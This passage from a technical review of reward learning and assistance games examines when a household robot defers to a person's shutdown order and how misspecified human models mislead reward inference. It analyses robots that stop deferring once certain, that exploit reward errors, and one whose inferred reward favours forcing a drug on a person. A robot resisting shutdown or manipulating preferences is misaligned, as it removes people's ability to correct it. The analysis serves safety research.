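This only appears to contradict the finding that a robot acting on a single estimate is especially obedient, because the two robots form their estimates at different times. Milli and colleagues' robot forms its estimate after hearing the order, so the order can change what it does. The robot in the signalling game has to decide whether a future answer is worth having, and it will see no value in one if it treats its current estimate as certain.

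### Options that a person can't compare

All of these games assume that the person can rank any two options. A sequel to the signalling paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, drops this assumption. Suppose one hotel is better than another by 4 on comfort but worse by 4 on price. Alice cares about both and has no fixed rate for trading one off against the other. If Rob makes her choose, she may pick one hotel today and the other tomorrow. If one hotel is better by 4 on both, she always picks it.

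A robot that assumes Alice has a single scale of value mistakes her reversals for errors. She is perfectly rational by her own standards, but the robot sees her as fallible, and if it is also certain of her preferences, it stops deferring to her. The paper argues that the usual data for training language models has this flaw, because the people who compare answers have to pick one.

The proposed remedy is to let people answer that they can't compare the options, and to have the robot learn several scales at once. Waiting for a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better on the robot's scales taken together. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the original game, where a rational person's decision was at least as good as anything the robot could do alone. Here the robot may be unable to rank waiting against acting, and the theory leaves the choice between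 them undecided.

For shutdown, the paper stops relying on uncertainty. The robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the person's shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. A large fixed bonus for complying wouldn't be enough, because the rewards from many tasks could add up to more. The designer also has to build the ranking in. If the robot learned it from examples that left out the instruction, it would learn to prefer whichever outcome people had chosen more often, staying on or shutting down, and try to bring that about.

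A robot like this obeys even when it is fully updated, as Nayebi's does. The proposal assumes that people are never wrong about whether they want a shutdown, and that the robot can tell for certain which acts comply. The paper notes that a similar absolute rule against killing might forbid a robot to drive, because any trip carries some risk of killing someone. It describes shutdown as more manageable, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, for instance by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

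### Which premise fails

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth argues that a robot might not defer because it might not value learning, or because it might not be certain to learn what people really prefer. These two reasons relate differently to Good's theorem about free evidence, which gives the off-switch argument much of its appeal.

Neth's worry about learning depends on rejecting the theorem's premise that the robot maximises expected utility. A designer can partly address the worry by building a robot that does maximise expected utility, but must then give up the kind of risk aversion that kept robots out of the lava. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* accepts that whether a robot can be relied on to update by Bayes' rule is a separate, open problem.

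The worry about people's real preferences leaves these premises alone. Good's theorem holds for unreliable evidence as well, since an agent can give a poor witness little weight. What fails is the robot's freedom to ignore the answer, so the value of waiting has two parts:

waiting = hearing the answer and then deciding − the cost of being bound by it

With the same belief from −4 to 24, a refusal lowers Rob's estimate of the booking to −0.47 if Alice errs 2% of the time. Rob would then drop the booking anyway, so being bound by her refusal loses nothing, and waiting and listening are both worth 10.07. If she errs 5% of the time, Rob's estimate after a refusal is still 1.36. He would go ahead if he could, so listening is worth exactly 10, and being bound reduces that by 0.24. A fully updated robot is the extreme case, where hearing the answer adds nothing and every mistaken refusal loses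 value.

Neth also complains that the right prior is as hard to specify as the right reward. That seems too strong for a single decision. With a belief from −40 to 60, Rob would defer to someone who was wrong 30% of the time, and many other wide priors would also work. The complaint is stronger for a robot that keeps learning. Evidence narrows any ordinary prior, so the designer can't rely on the initial spread and has to make sure the belief narrows to the right answer.

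## Can the robot's model of people be right?

The robot's belief narrows to the right reward only if the likelihood matches how people behave. Otherwise, more evidence can make the robot more confident in the wrong reward.

Suppose the robot in the room with the rug assumes that a protective person walks around the rug 90% of the time and an indifferent person 30% of the time. The person it serves is protective but often in a hurry, and walks around it only half the time. Each walk around the rug multiplies the robot's odds on "protective" by 3, and each walk across it divides them by 7. The table shows the robot's belief as the two kinds of walk alternate, alongside that of a robot that knows protective people walk around the rug half the time.

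| Walks observed | Belief in "protective", wrong model | Belief in "protective", right model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.85 |

With the wrong model, the robot drifts towards "indifferent" because the person's habits are closer to what it predicts for an indifferent person. It would learn the truth only if the person went round more than 64% of the time. Trusting each observation less slows the drift but doesn't reverse it. If the robot halved β, its two predictions would move to 75% and 40%, and after 20 walks it would still give "protective" a probability of only 0.08. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

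### How reliable is the person?

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that researchers usually fix β at 1 or some other value and use it for every kind of feedback. But demonstrating a task can be much harder than saying which of two trajectories is better, so the same person may be best modeled with a low β for demonstrations and a high one for comparisons.

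Ghosal and colleagues estimated β in a calibration phase. They gave a simulated person four known rewards in a grid world, asked for feedback five times on each, and chose the β that made the answers most probable. The robot then used this β to infer an unknown reward from five more answers. When the person's answers were very noisy, this robot lost much less reward than one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true β.

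Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a person slips and picks an option that is worse by 1 under their true reward. The probability of that choice is 0.27 if β = 1 but only 0.007 if β = 5, so at the higher value a single slip would lead the robot to nearly rule out that reward.

Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that, if the person never errs, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the robot assumes. The proof leaves out the likelihood's denominator, and the claim isn't true in general. In the rug example, going round earns 1 and crossing earns 2 − w. A person who never errs and has a penalty w of 2 goes round, but at β = 1 that choice has a probability of 0.73 if w is 2 and 0.99 if w is 6, so the robot favours the wrong penalty. The error is harmless here because going round is the better route under both penalties, which fits the experimental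 finding that a low β does little harm.

Jeon and colleagues got a similar result when they tested a wrong β₀, the coefficient for choosing between kinds of feedback. But the true β₀ did not always give the lowest regret, perhaps because they averaged regret over rewards drawn from the robot's belief, which gives a sharper belief lower regret.

People also make systematic mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who cared only about the most intense moment of an experience, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic about their luck. Estimating β reduced the robot's losses for the first two biases but not for optimism, where the best β changed from one reward to the next. Even where estimating β helped, a robot with an exact model of the bias often did much better.

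The right β also affects which kind of feedback the robot should ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations with error-free answers, the robot learned most from demonstrations at the start and more from comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations if the person's choices are noisy. A noisy demonstrator may produce any of a huge number of uninformative trajectories, whereas a comparison limits the choice to two.

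In a user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Demonstrations were hard to give because the controls were slippery. Estimating β from feedback on four of the rewards improved what the robot learned about the fifth from demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. But estimating β this way requires people to pursue an assigned reward, and they may be more or less careful when pursuing their own goals.

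### What else could the person have done?

A robot can have the right β and still be wrong about the options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

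Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who demonstrates a path through a grid with lava and a goal. The person picked the best path in their own choice set, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. The researchers excluded cases where the path wasn't in the robot's set, because the robot could then tell that its set was wrong. They drew six random pairs of sets for each type of mismatch in each of four grids. They measured regret relative to a robot that knows the person's real choice set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

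| Which sets contain the best path | How the robot's set differs from the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | It lacks some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Both | It has extra options | −0.04 |
| Both | It lacks some and has extra ones | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's | It has extra options | 0.228 |
| Only the robot's | It lacks some and has extra ones | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The top two rows cancel exactly because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns one type into the other.

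The worst-case regret in the bottom row was 24.7. The person may know only two bad paths and choose the one with slightly less lava. If every other path in the robot's set is shorter and has even less lava, the person's choice looks like the worst one available. The robot then infers that the person wants to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large choice set, which makes this extreme case less likely. But a large set can still mislead the robot, as their most realistic example shows. A person thinks of "goal" as the place where a path must end, so they never consider avoiding the lava by not going to the goal. The robot's set contains all of the person's paths plus that safe one, so it assumes the person rejected the safe path. Its regret is 0.666.

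The right set of options isn't obvious even for standard kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues treat a shutdown as a choice between stopping the robot and letting it finish, whereas Ghosal and colleagues let the person choose any stopping point along the plan. Allowing any stopping point changes little in the rug example. If the penalty falls equally on two squares of rug, stopping the robot at the edge multiplies the odds of a severe penalty versus none by 9.7 instead of 8.2.

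The difference can matter more for corrections. Metz and colleagues allow a correction to turn the robot's trajectory into any other, while Jeon and colleagues only allow it to bend the plan smoothly through a new point. If a robot used the wider set of possible corrections to interpret a push on its arm, it would assume the person had rejected every better trajectory, even though they could only bend the plan.

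### What does the person believe about the robot?

People may also judge a robot by what they wrongly think it can do. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) describe a vacuum robot that gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it avoids the living room. An owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating. The robot may conclude that the owner dislikes behaviour they would want if they knew why the robot was doing it.

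Gong and Zhang's method, GeReL, infers the person's reward and their beliefs about the robot together. It assumes that people use those beliefs to decide what the robot should do, then rate the robot by how closely its behavior matches. In a simulated 7 × 7 grid, one corner was worth 5 and another −5, and the person believed that the robot's "up" and "down" actions were reversed. The rewards GeReL inferred were a distance of 12.2 from the true ones. When the same method assumed that the person understood the robot, the distance was 26.7, and it inferred almost the opposite of the true reward.

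In a user study of GeReL, people saw a robot fetching coffee in the rain. It could use an umbrella and risk a spill, or get wet. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, with 12 valid responses in each group. The humanoid was less likely to spill in the simulation, but people expected it to spill more (3.58 on a five-point scale, against 2.92 for the wheeled robot). They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). GeReL recovered both differences from people's ratings of seven demonstrations. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet.

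The study was small and checked the inferred preferences only against each group's average answers. It therefore shows that false beliefs can reverse a conclusion, but not how accurately GeReL infers one person's preferences. Sikes and Sreedharan's 2026 experiments with language models suggest that the problem remains difficult even when the robot knows exactly what the person wrongly believes.

### When the robot lacks the right feature

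Suppose someone pushes a robot arm sideways because it is blocking their view of the television, and the push happens to lower the mug by two centimetres. The robot has a feature for the mug's height but none for the view. If β is fixed, the robot concludes that the person wants the mug lower.

In 2018, Bobu and colleagues studied corrections of this kind and had the robot estimate β separately for each push. The robot computes the gentlest push that would have caused the same change in the features it represents. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to change something other than those features, so the robot gives the correction a low β and barely changes its weights.

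This protects the robot from learning something false, but the robot still doesn't learn what is missing, so the person will have to push again next time. It also treats a clumsy push and a push for an unknown reason alike. And the robot can mistake a missing feature for a known one. If the arm blocks the view of the television only when it is high, the person will push it straight down, and the robot will confidently learn that they care about height. It will then keep the mug low even after the television is off. Milli and colleagues' trial period for obedience has a similar weakness.

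### How much damage a small error can do

No model of people will be exact, so designers need to know whether a nearly correct one leads to a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it may not. They compare the model with the person using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If actions are continuous, then for any data and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that tolerance of the model but leads the robot to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

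The proof constructs a person who follows the model except at the exact actions in the data. Suppose the robot saw someone steer with a force of 0.37. Under one particular θ, the person might be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to use a force almost exactly equal to 0.37. This range of forces is so small that the overall divergence stays small, but the robot's only observation falls inside it.

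Real people are unlikely to have biases aimed at the data, so Hong and colleagues looked for a condition that rules such cases out. They assume that the log-probability of each action curves downwards in θ at a rate of at least c, for both the model and the person. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate should never make someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Then, on average over datasets,

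squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between person and model

The divergence here is averaged over the situations the person actually encounters. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error, but the limit can be too high to be useful. For a person who discounts the future more than the robot assumes, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (gap between the discount factors) / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

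where γ₁ and γ₂ are the two discount factors. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this is 400. The squared error could then be as large as 800/c.

Their experiments are more encouraging than this bound. In grid worlds and a version of Lunar Lander, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the effects of their actions or were still learning the task. Small differences between the robot's model and these people's behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected demonstrations from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people, and the inferred reward improved steadily as they moved the robot's model towards it. But the robot had to infer only one number in each experiment, such as the position of the landing pad, and the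 theory assumes that a perfect model of the person would be enough to identify the reward.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found larger losses from the usual model, which assumes people are noisily rational. They simulated several biases in 20 small random problems with 64 possible rewards each. When the robot used the usual model, its belief could end up worse than if it had kept its prior.

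A robot can misjudge what a person values if it underestimates how short-sighted they are. Suppose a person values a slice of cake at 3 and an apple at 1. The apple is within reach and the cake is ten steps away. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, the cake is worth only 0.32 to them now, so they take the apple. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 concludes that they value the cake at no more than 1.1 apples. If it could bring either one immediately, it might well bring the apple.

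A robot that knows about a person's bias can learn more from them than from a perfectly rational person. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way however much they value speed. One who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if they value speed highly, and merges otherwise. The robot started with four equally likely rewards, and its average probability for the true one (a geometric mean) rose to 50% with the short-sighted driver but stayed at 25% with the driver who planned further ahead. In the random problems, all but one type of bias helped the robot learn at some strength of the bias.

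Noisy choices can also reveal how much a person cares about the difference between two options, because a noisy person errs less often when the difference is large. The choices of a person who never errs don't reveal this, since that person always picks the better option, however small the difference.

Designers won't know a person's biases exactly, but in many of Chan and colleagues' simulations knowing the type was enough. A robot that recognised short-sightedness but used the wrong formula for it still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. But it is hard to find out which type of bias a real person has.

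### The same behaviour with the opposite reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that a robot can't learn both people's rewards and their biases from behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. The robot sees only the behaviour, which many different pairs of planner and reward could produce.

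| What the person wants | How they choose | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| To keep off the rug | They usually pick the best option | Usually go round |
| To walk on the rug | They usually pick the worst option | Usually go round |
| Nothing in particular | They follow a habit, whatever the reward | Usually go round |

Under the standard likelihood, changing the sign of both β and the reward leaves the probability of every choice the same in every situation, because exp(βr) = exp((−β)(−r)). No amount of observed behaviour can therefore distinguish someone who wants an outcome and usually achieves it from someone who wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it.

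Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the robot favours simpler hypotheses, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well. A Bayesian can build this into the prior by halving a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. But a program that describes a sensible planner and reward needs only a short addition to reverse both. Another short addition turns any description of the behaviour into a person who wants to do exactly what they do, so every mistake counts as a preference. The sensible account may well be the longest of all, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

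The length of these additions depends on the programming language. In a language where reversing the planner and reward takes ten more bits, the reversed account is about a thousand times less probable. But a designer who picks a language for that reason is indirectly making an assumption about people.

Every method in the earlier sections excludes the reversed account by assuming that β is positive. The argument therefore doesn't show that reward learning fails in practice, but it does show that this assumption has to come from somewhere other than the person's behaviour. The robot also has more difficulty discovering biases for itself, since it can always explain a mistake as an unusual preference. Ghosal and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. When they made the simulated person extremely optimistic or short-sighted, all the rewards they sampled fitted the behaviour about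 equally well.

### What the robot can't learn even with the right model

Some ambiguity about the reward remains even if the robot's model of the person is exactly right. Researchers call a reward partially identifiable if unlimited data narrows it down to a set of rewards but no further. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what this set contains for different kinds of data.

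Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Suppose one possible reward gives the robot 3 points whenever it enters the hall and takes them away whenever it leaves. Without discounting, this adds the same amount to every trajectory with the same start and end, so it doesn't change which of them is best. The robot can't tell from the person's choices whether the bonus exists, but it doesn't need to know that to pick the best trajectory.

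Other ambiguities cause trouble when circumstances change. Suppose the robot's wheels leave a mark on the rug half the time. One person loses 4 from a mark and nothing from a clean crossing. Another loses 2 from any crossing. Both lose 2 per crossing on average, so they make the same choices about where to send the robot. If the owner then fits wheels that never leave marks, the first person would lose nothing from a crossing, but the second would still lose 2. The robot can't tell from the earlier choices which of them it serves.

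The same approach can show which errors in the model of the person are tolerable. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate ask when a robot with unlimited data and a wrong model still finds a reward that recommends the right behaviour. If the robot assumes noisy rationality, a wrong positive value of β changes only the scale of the reward it learns, which doesn't affect the behaviour the reward recommends. The robot can also learn from someone who isn't noisily rational, as long as their most frequent action in every situation is the best one. It finds a reward that reproduces the observed frequencies, and that reward makes the most frequent action best.

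This assumes that the robot can choose from all possible rewards. At the start of this section it had only two hypotheses, so it needed the person to go round the rug 64% of the time, not just more than half. Limited data also explains why β mattered so much in Ghosal and colleagues' work, where the robots had a fixed list of rewards and only five answers to learn from.

But the standard models do not tolerate an error in the discount factor or in the person's understanding of how the world works. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' results, which show that the error is limited under certain conditions, whereas Skalse and Abate ask whether the right behaviour is guaranteed. In the example of the apple and the cake, a robot with the wrong discount factor would stay wrong however often it watched the person choose.

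### Breaking the tie

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to state the necessary assumptions openly, such as that people don't usually aim for the worst option and that they understand some situations well enough to get what they want. Gong and Zhang specify in advance how people turn their goals and beliefs into ratings, and learn only the goals and beliefs. They argue that the impossibility result applies when this process is also unknown.

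They also concede that their method has no unique solution. A person who approves when the robot chooses "up" may want it to reach the top of the grid, or may want it at the bottom and think "up" moves it down. The robot can tell these cases apart only from finer details in the ratings, such as how strongly the person approves at different distances. Without those details, it relies on its prior about what people understand.

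Ghosal and colleagues' calibration phase can also break the tie. If the robot knows which reward a person is pursuing, it can infer the planner from their behaviour, including whether β is positive. The robot must now assume that people adopt the goal they are given and pursue it as they would their own. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to learn biases from demonstrations across many similar tasks, which proved difficult without prior knowledge.

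Using several kinds of signal helps if the designer trusts one of them. Adding more signals doesn't by itself rule out a reversed person, who would also say the opposite of what they want, press the switch at the wrong times and push the arm the wrong way. But if the robot assumes that people's answers to simple comparisons are usually right, it can use them to estimate β for pushes and shutdowns. It can also resolve the problem with the marks on the rug by asking the person to compare a crossing that left a mark with one that didn't.

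Larian and colleagues proved in 2026 that observing behaviour in different environments can separate rewards that agree in one environment. Watching the owner use robots with clean and dirty wheels would show whether the marks matter to them. It would not rule out the reversed person, because that hypothesis fits the owner's behaviour in every environment.

### Is there a reward to infer?

All of these replies assume that people have a reward and that the difficulty is finding it. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, a post about assistance games, disputes this. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked today, but would ask for more if someone forced it on them first. Suppose also that rewording the question could change the answer in either case. The post argues that people don't know their own reward and aren't even noisily rational about it.

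Suppose a Bayesian robot assumes that each answer matches the person's reward with probability 0.9. If the person wants heroin, the refusal has probability 0.1 and the later request 0.9, which multiply to 0.09. If they don't want it, the probabilities swap and the product is the same. Under a third reward, heroin is bad until the first dose and good afterwards, so both answers have probability 0.9 and the product is 0.81. The evidence therefore favours the third reward by nine to one over each of the other two. If life after the first dose scores highly enough under this reward, the robot's best plan is to force the drug on the person.

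A Bayesian robot can ignore what people say after someone has forced something on them, if the designer writes a likelihood that makes such an answer equally probable under every reward. This answers the post's argument that being Bayesian makes the problem worse because another kind of system could simply ignore those answers. But it is difficult to decide when to use this likelihood. We might be happy for a robot to persuade someone to try strawberries, which they dislike at first and later love. To distinguish this from the heroin case, the designer has to judge which changes of taste are legitimate, and the person's behaviour doesn't show that.

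Rohin Shah, whose comments prompted the post, agreed that updating on every possible reward while assuming people are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe". His narrower claim was that a robot that plays an assistance game optimally has no reason, relative to its prior, to manipulate what it learns, though a bad prior or likelihood can still make it behave badly.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues more generally against treating human values as a fixed formal object. Behaviour records what people chose, but a choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding. More data of the same kind can't settle which of these the robot should respect. In his view, assuming that people have a utility function doesn't solve this problem, because the assumption is itself a claim about what matters. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin,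 who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale. If Berlin was right, no set of weights in θ is correct.

Spizzirri objects that methods that learn several scales at once, like the one in the 2025 paper on incomplete preferences, only postpone the problem. When the robot acts, it has to pick one option, so it must weight the scales implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask the person, and asking every time becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows.

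He also argues that the meaning of a value changes as machines alter the world. A user may approve something only because an assistant has spent months winning their trust, and a feature that records whether the user approved would not record why. A Bayesian robot keeps revising its belief, but normally only over the features and rewards its designer listed at the start, so this criticism applies to it too.

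The argument depends on a contested view of value, and Spizzirri doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail. He accepts that one is often adequate for a tool with a narrow task and people watching it. The household robot may be such a tool. A number can predict which route its owner would prefer even if the owner's feelings about the rug don't fit into a complete theory of value. The number becomes less trustworthy as the robot makes decisions that change what its owner wants, or that trade off the rug against things the owner has never compared with it.

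## Is a full belief worth its cost?

In reward learning, designers commonly fit one reward to people's comparisons, without keeping a belief over possible rewards, and then limit how hard the system pursues it. Designers who take this third view accept that the learned reward will be wrong in places and rely on that limit to contain the damage. The method takes little compute and works for systems far larger than a household robot.

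### One reward, used with restraint

Metz and colleagues describe the usual procedure. People see pairs of trajectories and pick the better one in each. A neural network gives every step a reward, and training adjusts the network to minimise

−Σ log [exp(r(ξ⁺)) / (exp(r(ξ⁺)) + exp(r(ξ⁻)))]

where ξ⁺ is the trajectory the person preferred and ξ⁻ the other one. This is the noisily rational likelihood with β = 1, so training looks for the single reward that makes the answers most probable. If the network gives the person's choice a probability of 0.6, the next training step raises the score of ξ⁺ and lowers that of ξ⁻, each in proportion to the remaining 0.4. The computer needs only two scores per comparison. It doesn't plan with the reward or consider any other reward.

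The system then learns to earn this reward. To keep it from exploiting the reward's errors, designers commonly subtract a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. Let π₀(y) be the probability that it originally chose behaviour y, and let the penalty be λ times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old. The best policy is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ)

Suppose the household robot has three routes to the door. It takes its usual route with probability 0.7, a quicker one with probability 0.299, and squeezes behind the television with probability 0.001. The learned reward correctly gives the usual route 0 and the quicker one 1. No comparison included the route behind the television, and the learned reward happens to give it 4, though the owner would give it −5.

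| λ | Chance of quicker route | Chance of going behind the television | Average learned reward | Average reward to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.006 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.035 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.506 | 2.40 | −2.16 |

As λ falls, the learned reward keeps rising, but the owner's reward peaks and then collapses. With λ at 2, the robot improves and almost never goes behind the television, even though it has no estimate of what it doesn't know. But it takes the quicker route only 41% of the time, although the comparisons clearly favour that route. The penalty is the same for a change that the feedback supports as for one that nobody has judged. The designer also has to find a good λ by checking the results with the owner, because the collapse doesn't show in the learned reward.

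A learned reward can be useful without being accurate. Metz and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from different kinds of simulated feedback. In Humanoid, a simulated body that has to walk, agents came close to expert performance even though the learned rewards correlated poorly with the true one. In Ant, a four-legged body, the correlation was high but the agents fell short of that level. These agents worked in the environments their feedback came from, where many wrong rewards can lead to the right behaviour, so the result is weaker support for using a single reward in a new environment.

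Mehta and Losey extend the single-reward approach to physical feedback. They generate slightly deformed versions of a person's demonstrations, corrections and preferred trajectories, and train one reward to score the person's own version higher. In a Bayesian update, the likelihoods determine how much each kind of feedback counts. Baur and colleagues object that in this approach it depends on the designer's settings, such as how often training samples each kind.

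### What a belief adds

A full belief about the reward is useful only if the robot asks questions, takes precautions against being wrong, or defers. Otherwise, the mean reward is enough.

To choose a question, a robot needs to know what it is unsure about. Jeon and colleagues have it request the kind of feedback with the highest expected value of

log [P(c | θ) / Σ b(θ′) P(c | θ′)]

averaged over the rewards in its belief and the answers c that a person with each reward might give. If the belief contains only one reward, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the logarithm is 0 for every question. A single-reward robot therefore has no basis for preferring one question to another.

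A small example shows why this rule favoured demonstrations early on and comparisons later in Jeon and colleagues' simulations. Suppose eight rewards are equally probable, each makes a different route best, and the person never errs. One demonstration identifies the right reward, which provides 3 bits of information. A comparison has only two possible answers, so it provides at most 1 bit. Now suppose instead that only two rewards remain, and they have the same best route but different second-best routes. Another demonstration would show the same route under both rewards, but comparing the two second-best routes would identify the right reward.

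The rule can also account for the person's time. If a demonstration took a minute and a comparison ten seconds, three comparisons that each halved the list of eight would find the right reward in half the time of one demonstration. The best order therefore depends on how much effort each kind of feedback takes and how much the robot already knows.

Other methods fix the order of feedback types in advance. Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations to form a rough prior and then had the robot choose comparisons. In numerical experiments, this was significantly more efficient than choosing comparisons without demonstrations. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) extends the approach by also considering how well the person can answer when choosing questions.

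A belief can also help a robot judge when it has learned enough. Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, drew samples from the posterior and calculated how much reward the robot's current policy would lose under each one, as a share of the gap between the best policy and a random one. The robot declares that it has enough feedback when the loss is below a chosen limit in, for example, 95% of the samples.

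In their simulated grid world, the estimated loss fell nearly to zero after four demonstrations. With comparisons it fell but levelled off above zero, and with up to 40 emergency stops it kept fluctuating. The researchers also tried waiting until the belief was narrow, which worked less well because a robot can have a good policy while unsure about parts of the reward. No rule worked with emergency stops. On a standard accuracy score where 1 is perfect, the rule based on loss scored 0.05, and a rule that waited for the policy to stop changing scored 0.07.

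The evidence on caution comes from the lava experiments. The evidence on deference comes from the signalling version of the off-switch game, where a robot with a single best estimate never let the person decide. A penalty on unusual behaviour can make such a robot more cautious, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to value the person's decision.

### Where the cost comes from

Baur and colleagues call exact Bayesian updating doubly intractable because it requires two sums, both of which can be enormous. The first makes the probabilities add up to 1 and runs over every possible reward. Twenty features with ten possible values per weight give 10²⁰ rewards, and a neural network has far more than twenty weights. The second is part of the likelihood P(c | θ) and runs over everything the person could have done. Someone who demonstrates 20 steps with four possible actions at each step has chosen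 from about a trillion trajectories, and the robot has to repeat this sum for every reward.

A designer can treat the demonstration as 20 separate choices of action, which replaces the trillion terms with 80. But each term now depends on the action's long-term value under θ, so the robot has to solve a planning problem for every θ it considers.

Learning takes much less computation when the feedback is a choice between two options, as in a comparison or, under Jeon and colleagues' likelihood, a shutdown. Suppose the reward is linear in 20 features and the robot represents its belief by 10,000 candidate lists of weights. After a shutdown, it multiplies each list by the difference in feature totals between stopping and continuing. An ordinary computer does these 200,000 multiplications in a fraction of a second. The robot occasionally has to generate new candidates as the evidence rules out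 most of the old ones, and planning ahead for future questions can still take a lot of computation. But the household robot could learn from its off switch in a nearly Bayesian way with very little computation. The objection that a full belief takes too much computation is much stronger for demonstrations, written rewards and rewards with thousands or millions of parameters.

### Sampling from the posterior

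Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods that Ramachandran and Amir applied to this problem in 2007, avoids the sum over rewards. A simple version works as follows:

1. Start with any θ and calculate its prior probability times its likelihood.
2. Propose a random change to θ and calculate the same product for the new value.
3. If the new product is larger, move there. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one.
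4. Record the current θ and repeat.

In the example where the person pushed the robot off the rug, the product is 0.80 × 0.269 = 0.215 for a penalty of 0 and 0.15 × 0.731 = 0.110 for a penalty of 2. The sampler accepts a move from 0 to 2 with probability 0.51 and always accepts a move from 2 to 0. In the long run it records a penalty of 2 about 0.51 times as often as a penalty of 0, which matches the ratio of their exact posterior probabilities, 0.293 to 0.575.

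The sampler uses only ratios of probabilities, so the sum over rewards cancels. The sum over the person's options remains because it differs from one θ to the next. Demonstrations also still require a new plan for each proposed θ. If the sampler runs for long enough, the samples preserve the whole shape of the belief, including links between parameters.

### How MAVRL replaces sampling

Baur and colleagues' method, MAVRL, uses variational inference, which turns the problem into optimisation. The designer chooses a simple family of distributions, and the computer searches that family for the member closest to the posterior. MAVRL is also amortised, meaning that one trained network produces the distribution for every situation.

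This network, the encoder, takes a state and an action and returns a mean μ and a variance σ² for the reward there. A second network estimates Q, the long-term value of each action, so the method doesn't have to solve a planning problem for each reward. Each round of training has these steps:

1. Take a batch of each kind of feedback and run the encoder on the states and actions in it.
2. Draw a random reward for each one, μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise.
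3. Use these rewards and the estimates of Q to calculate how probable the feedback was.
4. Adjust both networks to improve the objective below.

Every kind of feedback has its own likelihood. Comparisons and demonstrations use the noisily rational model, with trajectory rewards for comparisons and Q for demonstrations. Stops use the model of accumulated mistakes described earlier. For ratings, the method assumes that a person divides the scale of reward at certain cutpoints ψ:

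P(rating k) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R)

Here R is the trajectory's total reward and F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Suppose there are three ratings, "bad", "fair" and "good", with cutpoints at 0 and 2. A trajectory worth 1 would get "fair" with probability 0.46 and each of the others with probability 0.27. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so the gap between "fair" and "good" can differ from the gap between "bad" and "fair".

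The likelihoods all enter a single objective, which training maximises:

Σ E[log P(feedback | R, Q)] − λ_KL KL(q ‖ prior) + λ_TD L

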